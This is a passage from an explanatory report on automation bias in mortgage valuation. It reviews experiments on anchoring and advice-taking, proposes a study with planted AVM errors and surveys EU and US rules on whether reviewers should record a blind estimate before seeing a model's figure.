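The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected deciding first to be slower. Some radiologists took six times as long as others, and the standard error of the difference between the groups was about 42 seconds, so deciding first could have added more than a minute without the experiment detecting it. The BancaMia committees took only slightly longer when they decided first, and that difference could have been due to chance.

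The radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output were less inclined to say that it had sped up their work. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 2.5, compared with 4.2 for those who saw the output immediately. They also found the AI's advice useful for only 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for the other group. This gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five X-rays and about 30 for the last five, so the radiologists who decided first may have become less interested in the AI as they went along. That could be a problem for a lender that wants its reviewers to take the AVM seriously when it is right.

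Neither result shows that a blind valuation would be quick. The radiologists and the committees had to examine each case anyway, so deciding first added little work, as it would for an appraiser who already does a full valuation. It would add much more for a desk reviewer who now spends ten minutes checking an AVM's figure against a few recent sales. If an independent estimate takes that reviewer 40 minutes, each file would take about five times as long.

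### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the proposal by randomly assigning appraisers to see an AVM's figure either at the start or only after recording their own estimate. Both groups should be able to revise their value at the end. Otherwise only the appraisers who estimated first would get a second look at the house, and that second look might explain any improvement.

Some of the AVM's figures should contain planted errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues did something similar with their advice, leaving half of it unchanged and randomly moving the rest towards or away from the right answer. The researchers could take houses whose values are reliably known and raise or lower some of the AVM's figures by 15%. Different appraisers should see different figures for the same house, so that an unusually difficult house doesn't distort the results.

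Planted errors would solve the measurement problem in Green and Chen's experiment, because researchers could calculate an anchoring index from the final values alone. Suppose a house is worth $400,000, and the planted figures are $340,000 and $460,000:

| | Average final value after seeing $340,000 | Average final value after seeing $460,000 | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVM's figure first | $376,000 | $424,000 | 0.40 |
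| Own estimate first | $382,000 | $418,000 | 0.30 |

The 0.10 difference would be the effect of estimating first. If appraisers' values have a spread of 8%, detecting a difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 900 valuations with planted errors. If each appraiser valued 12 houses, four of them with planted errors, the study would need about 225 appraisers. It would probably need more, because some appraisers may defer on every house and others on none. Planting more errors per appraiser would reduce the number of appraisers needed, but they might then notice the errors and stop trusting the AVM.

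The researchers should also count how often appraisers reject sound figures. Suppose that out of 100 AVM figures, 10 contain planted errors. Appraisers who see the AVM first catch 5 of the errors and wrongly challenge 9 of the 90 sound figures. Those who estimate first catch 6 errors but wrongly challenge 18 sound figures. Estimating first therefore catches one more error but leads to nine more needless investigations. Whether that is worth it depends on what an investigation costs and how much the lender could lose on a bad loan.

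A third group that never sees the AVM's figures would show whether the other appraisers' first estimates stay independent. If the first estimates of appraisers who see the figures afterwards gradually move closer to the AVM's, while the third group's do not, those appraisers are learning to value houses as the AVM does. Twelve houses may be too few for this to happen, so the researchers would ideally follow the appraisers for several months.

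A lender could run much of this experiment itself. It could randomize the order on live applications, but it should plant errors only in closed files. Recent sale prices would provide a rough check on the values, as long as the appraisers didn't know them.

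## When does a blind estimate fail, and what else helps?

Recording an estimate first may protect appraisers from the model's mistakes, but it can make them too attached to their own figure. The estimate may also be less independent than it looks, and a busy appraiser may rush it. A lender can limit these problems by changing what happens after the appraiser records the estimate.

### Holding on to the first estimate

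Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group knew what each food was, gave an estimate, saw five randomly chosen estimates from other people, and then gave a final answer. The other group knew each food only by a letter and saw six estimates from people who had known what it was.

| | Average error (calories) |
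|---|---|
| First estimate, knowing the food | 91.2 |
| Final answer, knowing the food | 76.2 |
| Final answer, not knowing the food | 66.0 |
| Plain average of a student's first estimate and the five others | 55.2 |

Students who didn't know which food they were judging did better than students who did. Those who knew the food kept their first estimate unchanged in 52.5% of cases, although it was typically no better than the other five estimates. Their final estimates were about as accurate as an average of two opinions, even though they had six.

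One explanation for this egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for anyone else's. Similarly, an appraiser reviewing an AVM remembers the reasons for their own valuation, such as a damp wall or three comparable sales, but may see only a value and a confidence level from the model.

A second experiment, with 89 students, suggests that recording a first estimate isn't the problem. Nobody gave a first estimate this time, yet students who knew the food were still off by 76.0 calories on average, compared with 66.1 for those who didn't. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that knowing the food was enough for people to form an opinion and favour advice close to it.

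An appraiser who has inspected a house will probably have a figure in mind whether or not the lender asks for it. Hiding the house from the appraiser might reduce attachment to that figure, but it would also hide useful details, such as a new kitchen. The students lost little by not knowing what the food was because they had no special knowledge of calories.

Changing the question appraisers are asked may help. In a separate paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people who answered from another person's perspective gave less weight to their own opinions and were more accurate. A lender could try asking appraisers what value a colleague would choose after seeing both figures.

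### Problems with seeing the advice first

People don't necessarily use advice better when they see it before forming an opinion. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, compared showing advice before and after people formed an opinion in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of them, in which lay people guessed someone's age from a photograph.

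In the first, half of the 605 participants received advice before they saw the photograph, and the others guessed before receiving it. The advice was the median guess of a separate group, so it was usually reasonable. People who received the advice first trusted it less and tended to answer slightly above or below it. An appraiser who sees a model's figure of $430,000 might similarly sign off on $426,000 to avoid seeming to copy it. A count of exact matches would then miss the model's influence.

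The second study had 1,232 participants. Some received bad advice, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. People who saw bad advice before guessing shifted their guesses towards it. Those who guessed first were less influenced by it and more accurate overall. This is better evidence for blind numerical estimates than the re-arrest experiment, in which predicting first brought people closer to the model. But guessing ages takes seconds, and participants thought the advice came from another person.

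Guessing first also had a drawback, because people tended to ignore advice that was far from their own guess. That would be sensible if the model's data left out a new kitchen, but not if the appraiser had made a mistake. An appraiser who measures an 1,800-square-foot house as 1,400 might value it $40,000 too low, then dismiss the model's figure as too high. Software that automatically refers large gaps between the two values for investigation would catch this error.

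### When the estimate isn't really blind

Appraisers can learn a model's habits, as people did in the New York pilot, or hear a number they aren't supposed to know, as some refinance appraisers seem to have done. They can also look up a free online estimate, which may rely on much of the same data as the lender's AVM.

Appraisers can also pass their own figure on to a colleague. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think a decision through before asking for advice are more likely to reveal their conclusion when they ask. An appraiser who has recorded $405,000 might say, "I've got 405, does that look right?", and the colleague's answer would then no longer be independent. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who reveal their own figure gain less from averaging it with the advice,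 because the two share errors.

How much a leak matters depends on what the lender wants from the estimate. In the earlier example, where the expert's errors had a spread of 8% and the model's 6%, giving the model a weight of 0.64 produced a spread of 4.8% in the final value. If the "blind" estimate has moved 30% of the way towards the model's figure, the same weight gives a spread of 4.9%, which is almost as accurate.

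The same leak weakens the check for large errors much more. For the house with subsidence, the gap between the AVM's $480,000 and the appraiser's independent $395,000 was enough to trigger an investigation. With the leak, the appraiser would record $420,500, and the gap would be 12%, below the lender's 15% threshold, so nobody would investigate.

A lender can withhold the AVM's figure until the appraiser has locked in an estimate, and can ask for that estimate before the appraiser consults colleagues. Neither step would stop appraisers from learning how the model tends to value properties.

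### Time and careless estimates

A lender can limit the extra time that blind estimates take by asking for them on only a random sample of files. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of ten files, adding a 40-minute blind estimate to one file increases the total time by 40%, compared with 400% for adding one to every file. This doesn't protect the other nine files from automation bias, but the lender can compare them with the sampled files to see whether reviewers reach different values when they see the model's valuation first.

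Reviewers may also enter a rough number just to unlock the model's figure, though there is little evidence on how often they would. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses house-price estimates from 437 lay participants. Filters for careless-looking answers, such as long runs of the same number, would remove 16 of them. But these participants had only 12 houses to price and earned a bonus for accuracy, whereas a salaried reviewer with a backlog has less reason to take care.

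Careless estimates can make the final value less accurate if the lender uses a formula to combine them with the model's. Suppose the spread of a reviewer's errors rises from 8% to 15%, while the lender still gives the model a weight of 0.64. The combined spread would be 6.6%, compared with 6% for the model alone. A lender could guard against this by requiring reviewers to submit their comparable sales with the estimate, and by checking estimates against later sale prices. Reviewers whose estimates don't make the combined value more accurate should get less weight.

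### Combining the figures by a fixed rule

When reviewers cling to their first estimate, the best solution is for the lender to combine that blind estimate with the model's, using a weight chosen in advance, rather than ask them to revise it.

Suppose an appraiser values a house at $430,000, the AVM returns $390,000, and the house is really worth $400,000. With free revision, the result depends on how the appraiser reacts to the model's figure:

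| What happens next | Final value | Error on this house | Spread of errors over many houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appraiser keeps the first estimate | $430,000 | $30,000 | 8.0% |
| The appraiser moves 39% of the way to the model | $414,400 | $14,400 | 5.4% |
| The appraiser copies the model | $390,000 | $10,000 | 6.0% |
| The lender gives the model a weight of 0.64 | $404,400 | $4,400 | 4.8% |

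The fixed rule does especially well here because the true value lies between the two figures. When both figures are too high or both are too low, the rule does worse than picking the one closer to the true value. The last column accounts for this, assuming the errors are independent.

Free revision is probably less accurate than the second row suggests, because many people keep their own figure or copy the model's instead of compromising. If appraisers kept their own figure on six files out of ten and copied the model's on the other four, the spread would be 7.3%, assuming their choices were unrelated to which figure was more accurate.

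Appraisers could do slightly better than the fixed rule by recognising which figure was closer. If the errors follow a bell curve, picking the closer figure every time would give a spread of 4.1%, compared with the rule's 4.8%, and nobody could do that. To beat the rule by a wide margin, appraisers would need to know something specific about the house.

The calorie experiment also supports a fixed rule, since the plain average was more accurate than the students' own revisions. There seems to be no comparable test with appraisers and an AVM.

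A fixed rule gives the wrong value when the appraiser knows something that is missing from the model's data. For the house with the new kitchen, the rule would combine the appraiser's $405,000 and the model's $380,000 into $389,000, which is $16,000 too low. The lender could ask appraisers to list such facts with their blind estimate, then correct the data and rerun the model. The lender would need to log every change, because some reviewers may adjust the data to get the figure they want, as loan officers did at the European bank.

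Appraisers might also exaggerate to offset the rule. If their estimate gets a weight of 0.36, they have to raise it by about $28,000 to raise the final value by $10,000. The Swiss loan officers similarly proposed higher ratings because they expected a credit officer to lower them.

### Warnings and valuation software

A fixed rule doesn't improve the estimates that go into it. One way to improve the appraiser's estimate is to reduce the influence of other numbers in the file, such as the asking price.

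In South Africa, Evans and colleagues asked 42 valuers and 46 students to value an invented office building in Cape Town. The file contained a deliberately low asking price of R11 million. Half were due to get an ordinary valuation spreadsheet, and the others a version that guided them through each step, helped them compare market data and flagged unlikely entries. At the end, this version explained anchoring and let them adjust their value with a slider.

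Values varied slightly less with the guided version, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their standard deviation was 14.8% of the average value, compared with 15.6% for the ordinary spreadsheet. The guided group's average was, if anything, closer to the asking price, at R13.4 million compared with R13.9 million for the ordinary spreadsheet. After the explanation of anchoring, 16 of the 41 people in that group changed their value, nine of them towards the asking price. Only three of the 16 were valuers.

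Every group in the experiment saw the asking price, so it can't show how much anchoring there was to remove. Only about 3% of the valuers invited took part, and they may not have been typical.

Evans and colleagues also summarise three earlier experiments. In one from 2000, George and colleagues found that valuation software did not weaken anchoring on a listing price, even when the software included a warning. In Germany, Lausberg and Dust (2017) tested three versions of a spreadsheet on 43 experts and 46 novices, who valued an office building after seeing its book value. The version with the most support produced more accurate and more consistent values than the other two, but took longer to use. Adding only a warning was less effective.

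In the third, Tidwell and Gallimore (2014) gave some participants access to CoStar, a commercial property database, when they valued vacant industrial land. A previous expert's opinion seemed to influence these participants less, and easy access to data encouraged them to use more comparable sales. Together, the experiments suggest that making evidence easier to find helps more than telling people about bias. But the studies are small, and none used a model's value as the anchor.

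### Comparing pairs of homes

Appraisers also make mistakes that have nothing to do with an anchor. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested whether a review could reduce such mistakes without showing people a price. In *(De)Noise*, they randomly assigned their 643 lay participants to one of five ways of reviewing their estimates for 30 apartments:

| How people reviewed their estimates | Share of estimates changed | Average fall in error |
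|---|---|---|
| One by one | 29% | $7,600 |
| One by one, with the model's price | 67% | $104,900 |
| In random pairs | 29% | $400 |
| In pairs they had ranked differently from most people | 39% | $33,100 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the majority's view shown | 43% | $28,100 |

The gains from reviewing one by one or in random pairs were not statistically significant, so a second look alone did little. The well-chosen pairs helped because they directed people to estimates that were probably wrong. For example, someone who had priced a large apartment below a small one might see the two side by side. Telling people which apartment most others thought was more expensive made no significant difference, perhaps because they could already guess which one it was.

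The results for consistency were similar. The average distance between a person's estimate and the group's average fell by about $122,000 with the model's price and about $26,000 with either kind of well-chosen pair. It did not fall significantly with the other two methods.

The model's price helped most, but it can pass on the model's errors. The well-chosen pairs avoid this because the software that selects them learns from people's comparisons, not from sale prices. However, this software can still reinforce mistakes that most people make. If nearly everyone undervalues basement flats, someone who prices one correctly may be asked to reconsider. Reviewing properties in pairs also took longer than reviewing them one by one.

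A lender could adapt the method by showing appraisers a new house beside one they had valued recently. Licensed appraisers make fewer large errors than lay people, so the gains would probably be smaller.

### Showing the evidence without the recommendation

Lenders could also show reviewers the model's evidence but hide its conclusion. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this with 302 lay people, who sorted 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, into low, medium and high prices. A model calculated how strongly each feature, such as a house's age or location, counted for or against each price class. The researchers chose the houses so that the model misclassified half of them.

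| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| The evidence about all three classes, but no prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% |
| The evidence about the predicted class, without its name | 54.2% | 41.3% |

Showing people the evidence about every class greatly reduced their agreement with wrong predictions, and they took about 18 minutes whichever version they used. Hiding the name of the predicted class was much less useful, because people couldn't tell what the evidence was for and often ignored it.

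The benefit would be smaller with a better model. If the model were wrong about only 10 houses in every 100, then at the same rates, hiding its prediction would prevent about two mistaken agreements and cause about six mistaken disagreements. That would be worthwhile only if missing an error cost the lender more than about three times as much as rejecting a sound prediction.

People can also reach the model's wrong answer from its evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, but the correct answer was high. In a follow-up study, everyone who saw the evidence about all three price classes chose medium. The equivalent for an AVM would be to show its comparable sales and adjustments without the final value. An appraiser could then avoid anchoring on that value but still repeat the AVM's errors by relying on the same badly chosen sales.

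### Learning when to show the model's figure

The best procedure may vary from case to case. Gao and colleagues developed a system that decides whether to consult a person and what to show them. It learns from past cases in which people worked under different conditions. For each new case, it predicts the error under each option, adds the cost of the person's time and picks the option with the lowest total. If that cost rises, the system can adjust its choices without retraining.

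They tested it on chest X-ray assessments by 159 professional radiologists. The system could use an AI's estimate alone, ask a radiologist who hadn't seen it, or ask one who had. When radiologists' time wasn't counted against it, the system hid the AI's estimate for 39 of 65 test X-rays for one condition and only 4 for another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the system scored about 0.025 higher than always showing the estimate. The gain is small, but it suggests that a lender might do better to hide an AVM's figure for some kinds of property and show it for others.

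Gao and colleagues also tested the system on the house-price data from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. In that experiment, lay people priced all 12 of their assigned houses before seeing any model's figures, so they couldn't first learn how the model tended to price houses. They then revised each estimate with help from one of two models, which cut their average error by about 6 percentage points. The two models were about equally accurate, but the one that used two facts the researchers had disguised from participants helped slightly more. This fits the idea that a model is most useful when it uses information the reviewer doesn't have.

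For each house, the new system had a person's blind estimate and both models' figures. It could use one of the three or have the person revise their estimate after seeing a model's figure. Its average error was 10.5%, compared with 13.4% for always using the better model. It used the revision option in only 29 of 1,044 cases and did about as well without it. Almost all the gain therefore came from choosing among the three original figures, which is closer to a fixed rule than to free revision.

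The gain may not carry over to new houses, because the researchers tested the system on new people but not necessarily on new houses. The system may have learned which model was closer for particular properties. When they repeated the test with two other random divisions of the participants, the gain disappeared in one of them. They also simulated many of the human revisions and treated the blind estimates as free. They didn't compare the system with a weighted average of the figures, which would have been simpler and might have done as well.

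A lender that always shows the AVM's figure can't learn from its files when to show it. It would need to show the figure in some files and hide it in others, ideally at random.

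## What do the rules ask of reviewers, and how would a blind step fit?

None of the main rules for valuers and lenders requires an expert to record an estimate before seeing a model's figure. Most require independent judgement without saying when the expert should exercise it. This was the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | Order of information |
|---|---|---|---|
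| EU AI Act, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | Awareness of automation bias and the power to override | None |
| International Valuation Standards | 31 January 2025 | Professional judgement | None |
| RICS standard on AI | 9 March 2026 | Professional judgement, with written reasons | None |
| US quality-control rule for AVMs | 1 October 2025 | Controls that each lender designs | None |
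| US appraiser-independence rules | Already in force | No target value for the appraiser | None, and the appraiser may have the sales contract |
| US duty to analyse the sales contract | Already in force | Analysis, and a statement in the report | None |

### Awareness in the EU

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The supplier must enable the people overseeing such a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, to interpret its output and to override it. The only fixed procedure is a check by two people, which applies to remote biometric identification and not to credit.

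Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. The experiments on anchoring support them, since real estate students still anchored after a course had covered the subject, and warnings in valuation software did little. But the Act's article on oversight allows measures beyond awareness, which the supplier can build into the system or specify for the lender to carry out. For example, credit-scoring software could hide the score until the loan officer has recorded a provisional decision.

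These duties don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027, the date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A private lender's model that is already in use by then will be exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, classify AI as high-risk if it scores people for consumer loans or mortgages. They exclude AI that only values collateral (the property securing a loan) or only assesses companies. The oversight rule would therefore cover a house buyer's credit score, but not the AVM's figure for the house or a bakery's grade if the bakery is a company. The draft is less clear about a baker who is a sole trader, because it counts sole traders as people but one of its examples excludes a score based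 only on business data. The AVM could lose its exemption if the lender built it into the same system as the buyer's score, because under the draft, linked components are assessed together when their joint output materially influences a decision.

### Written reasons from valuers

Under the International Valuation Standards, no model can produce a compliant valuation unless a valuer applies professional judgement. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* also requires RICS members to assess how reliable an AI's output is and put their reasons in writing.

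Neither standard tells valuers to form their own view before seeing the AVM's figure. A valuer who opened the file, saw the AVM's $380,000, found it reasonable and explained why in writing would probably comply, even without recording an independent value.

### What American appraisers may see

Six US agencies wrote the rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024). It took effect in October 2025, according to *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. The rule covers lenders, and companies that turn mortgages into securities, when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home. Their controls must aim for a high level of confidence in the estimates, guard against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, include random sample tests and comply with anti-discrimination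 law.

Each lender decides how to do this. A minority of the roughly 50 commenters wanted more detailed instructions, and one argued that community banks might need them. The agencies replied that a more prescriptive rule would become unmanageable as the technology changed.

The rule exempts a licensed appraiser's use of an AVM while preparing an appraisal and a lender's use of one only to review a finished valuation, though deference to the AVM could matter a great deal in both cases. The agencies reason that an appraiser must reach a conclusion that is supportable without the AVM. The rule does cover AVMs used for an "evaluation", a valuation whose author needs no appraisal licence.

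But an appraiser can support a value without having reached it independently. Suppose the appraiser sees an estimate of $380,000, then finds three comparable sales that point to $385,000. The report would look sound even if a better choice of sales pointed to $405,000. One commenter told the agencies that some appraisers may use AVMs to gauge a starting point, which could anchor them to the AVM's estimate.

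Separate rules protect appraisers from pressure. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the value of a borrower's main home must rest on the independent judgement of whoever prepares the valuation, and lenders may not use threats, payments or instructions to change it. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, explains that lenders may not set a target value, whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a range. A lender may still ask the appraiser to consider more information about the property, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence*.

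Fannie Mae's more specific *Appraiser Independence Requirements* (2023) bar anyone from giving an appraiser "an anticipated, estimated, encouraged, or desired value" or a proposed loan amount. An AVM's figure is an estimated value, so on a plain reading the lender can't send it to the appraiser. The clause has no time limit, so sending the figure after the appraisal and inviting a revision could break it too. The clause also bars requesting an estimated value from an appraiser, so a lender should take legal advice before asking for a provisional estimate.

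The lender can ask an appraiser to explain a valuation or correct factual errors. It could write, "County records give the floor area as 1,650 square feet. Please check yours," without mentioning $380,000.

A blind step therefore fits more easily into the work of the lender's own reviewers. Fannie Mae allows in-house staff to review appraisals and use AVMs. Anyone doing a substantive review must have suitable training and qualifications in appraisal, and lenders must keep this work separate from selling loans.

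### The exception for the contract price

The ban on target values has a large exception for the sales contract. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires the lender to give the appraiser the complete signed contract, and the appraiser must state whether they analysed it. The Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), the American profession's rulebook, also require appraisers to analyse any agreement of sale.

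A lender must not tell an appraiser that an owner who is refinancing needs a valuation of $411,500, but if a buyer has agreed to pay that amount for the same house, the lender has to send the appraiser a document containing the number. The appraiser can then infer, without being told, that a lower value would cause trouble.

Mark Palim and Eric Rosenblatt, two vice-presidents at Fannie Mae, made four proposals for appraisals in October 2016, in Fannie Mae's *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals*:

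- **Equal weighting.** Appraisers would have to treat high and low comparable sales symmetrically in the final step. In the earlier example, this would have produced $405,000 instead of the $411,500 contract price. However, appraisers could still reach the price through their adjustments, which made up most of the gap between the repeat appraisals.
- **Clearer definitions, and photographs from earlier appraisals.** Appraisers would then describe the same house more consistently, and would find it harder to justify a higher value by marking down a comparable's condition.
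- **A range of value.** An appraiser might report $390,000 to $420,000. The lender would have to decide which figure to lend against, since an 80% loan on the $411,500 price is 84% of the bottom of that range. Appraisers might also widen the range until it included the price, so the lender would need to track its width as well as how often later sales fell inside it.
- **Withholding the contract price.** Palim and Rosenblatt put this one most cautiously, suggesting only that the industry consider it.

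They also report that a low appraisal raises buyers' chance of renegotiating a lower price from 8% to 51%, while the chance that the loan is delayed or fails to close rises only from 25% to 32%.

### Appraisers' objections

Many appraisers dislike the idea of withholding the price. Ryan Lundquist, who writes the Sacramento Appraisal Blog, considers the contract valuable market data. If ten buyers offer $300,000 for a house and the appraiser says $280,000, Lundquist suspects the appraiser may have missed something.

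That is a good reason for someone to consider the price, but it doesn't have to be the appraiser. The lender already has the contract. If the appraiser moves the appraisal towards the price and the lender then checks the price against that appraisal, the lender counts the same evidence twice.

Appraisers need the contract's other terms more than they need the price. A blog post by the New York appraisal firm Miller Samuel, from around the time of the subprime crisis, points out that the terms show who is selling, what the sale includes and whether the seller has offered concessions. A commenter on the post describes appraising a flat in Manhattan after a retaining wall had collapsed. Each owner owed between $10,000 and $20,000 for repairs, and the appraiser learned this only from the contract. A lender could pass on such facts without the price, but Fannie Mae requires lenders to send the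 whole contract.

Miller Samuel also objects that blind values cannot be exact. An appraiser might value a home at $1,000,000 when the contract price is $1,001,000, and that 0.1% shortfall can disrupt a loan that sits exactly at the lender's limit. Yet Miller Samuel estimates in the post that the best achievable precision is about 3%. This seems to be more an argument against treating appraisals as exact than against blind valuation. A lender that ignored gaps of up to 3% would accept a value of $405,000 for the $411,500 house. Even 3% may be optimistic, given how widely the blind appraisals of foreclosed homes varied.

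A commenter on Lundquist's blog predicts that half of all appraisals would come in below the price if appraisers gave the contract no weight, and that many buyers could not find the extra cash. The first prediction is plausible. As a check on the second, if the share of low appraisals rose from 8% to 50% and Palim and Rosenblatt's rates stayed the same, about 3 more loans in every 100 would be delayed or fail, and about 18 more buyers in every 100 would renegotiate a lower price. But those rates might well change, because sellers may take a low appraisal less seriously if half of all appraisals are low.

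Appraisers can often find the price anyway. Lundquist notes that they would probably see it in the local listings database while the sale was pending. Miller Samuel calls it naive to think that hiding the price would make appraisers unbiased while their income depends on clients who want the deal to close. That criticism is fair because an appraiser who doesn't know the price may still guess high to be safe.

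In *What's in a Sales Contract?*, an article from the training company McKissock, the appraiser and teacher Steven Vehmeier suggests a compromise in which appraisers form an initial value before reading the contract, then adjust it for any terms that matter, such as a promise to replace the roof. Under USPAP, appraisers must analyse the contract, but Vehmeier finds no clear guidance on what they should look for. If no rule sets when they must read it either, appraisers could follow his suggestion without a rule change. Vehmeier thinks it would also protect them from fraudsters who inflate the contract price and hope that the appraiser will search for comparable sales near that price.

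The compromise works as a check only if the appraiser can't quietly replace the first value. Another commenter on Lundquist's blog admits they would not simply keep a value that came in $1,000 or $2,000 below the contract price. A change that small is harmless, but without a record of the first value, the lender couldn't tell it from a change of $15,000.

### An illustration of one review

The following example is invented. No rule prescribes this procedure, and no study has tested it on appraisers.

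An owner wants to refinance the house with the new kitchen and borrow $320,000. The lender will lend up to 80% of the home's value, so the house must be worth at least $400,000. The lender's in-house reviewer gets the inspection report, photographs and local sales, but not the loan amount, the owner's estimate or the AVM's figure.

1. The reviewer values the house at $405,000, with a range of $365,000 to $445,000. If the reviewer's errors have a spread of 8%, a range this wide should contain the true value nearly four times out of five. The reviewer also lists the comparable sales and notes the new kitchen. The software then locks the entry.
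2. The software compares the estimate with the AVM's $380,000. The gap is 6.6% of the AVM's figure, below the lender's threshold of 15%, so the reviewer now sees the AVM's figure and the sales behind it.
3. One of those sales is a nearby house that the reviewer had missed. The reviewer adds it and lowers the value to $402,000. The written explanation attributes the $3,000 change to that sale, and most of the remaining $22,000 gap to the unrecorded kitchen.
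4. The lender divides $320,000 by $402,000, gets 79.6%, and approves the valuation. Using the AVM's figure, the ratio would have been 84.2%.

The reviewer moved only 12% of the way to the AVM's figure, which makes sense because a specific fact explains most of the gap. Without such a fact, the lender might do better to combine the two figures by a fixed rule.

The reviewer of the house with subsidence notices cracks in the photographs and records a value of $395,000. This is far enough below the AVM's $480,000 that the software sends the file to a second reviewer before the first can revise anything. The second reviewer records $405,000 without seeing either figure, then opens both valuations, finds that the AVM has no data on the cracks, and orders a structural inspection. If the inspection supports a value of $400,000, the lender will lend at most $320,000, compared with $384,000 on the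 AVM's figure.

The right threshold depends on how much extra work the lender will accept. With the earlier spreads of 8% for the reviewer and 6% for the AVM, and independent errors, the choice looks like this:

| Gap that triggers a second review | Files referred when the AVM has made no unusual mistake | Chance of referring a house that the AVM values 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 in 100 | 84% |
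| 15% | 13 in 100 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 in 100 | 31% |

Even a fairly strict threshold misses some large errors, because the reviewer may also have valued the house too high. If reviewers saw the AVM's figure first and moved 39% of the way towards it, the 15% threshold would catch about 12% of these errors instead of 60%. If each second review takes 40 minutes, referring 13 files in 100 would add about five minutes per file on average.

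### Records and a random sample

To find out whether the blind step is worth its cost, the lender would need to keep more than the final value:

| Record | What the lender can check |
|---|---|
| First value, range and comparable sales, with the time of entry | Whether the reviewer did real work before seeing the AVM's figure |
| The AVM's figure and version, and the inputs and output of every run | Whether anyone changed the inputs to get a more convenient figure |
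| Final value and the reason for any change | How far reviewers move, and whether a fact about the house justifies it |
| The second reviewer's blind value | Whether large gaps come from the AVM or from the first reviewer |
| Minutes spent | What the step costs |
| Later sale prices and defaults | Whether the changes made the values more accurate |

In the United States, these records could also contribute to the random sample tests that the AVM rule requires. But lenders generally have to give mortgage applicants copies of written valuations developed for their application. A locked first estimate might count as such a valuation, so a lender should settle this before introducing the blind step.

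The records can't show what reviewers would have done without the blind step. To find out, the lender should have the software pick one file in ten at random and show the AVM's figure from the start. Reviewers shouldn't choose these files, because they might pick the easy ones. To limit the risk from errors, a second reviewer could value each of these houses blind before the lender pays out the loan. The lender would then have both a model-first value and a blind value for each house.

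If seeing the AVM's figure first increases deference, final values in the sample should be closer to that figure. Suppose the gaps between final values and AVM figures have a spread of 6% in the sample and 7% in the other files. The lender would need about 1,830 files, 183 of them in the sample, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 150 files a month, collecting them would take about a year, and the lender would need longer if some reviewers defer much more than others.

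To see whether closer agreement meant more mistakes, the lender could compare both figures with contract prices that the reviewers hadn't seen. But the sample would contain too few large errors to show how often reviewers catch them. If the AVM is badly wrong on 2 houses in every 100, only about four of the 183 sample files would contain such an error. To get more, the lender would have to run the sample for several years or plant errors in closed files.
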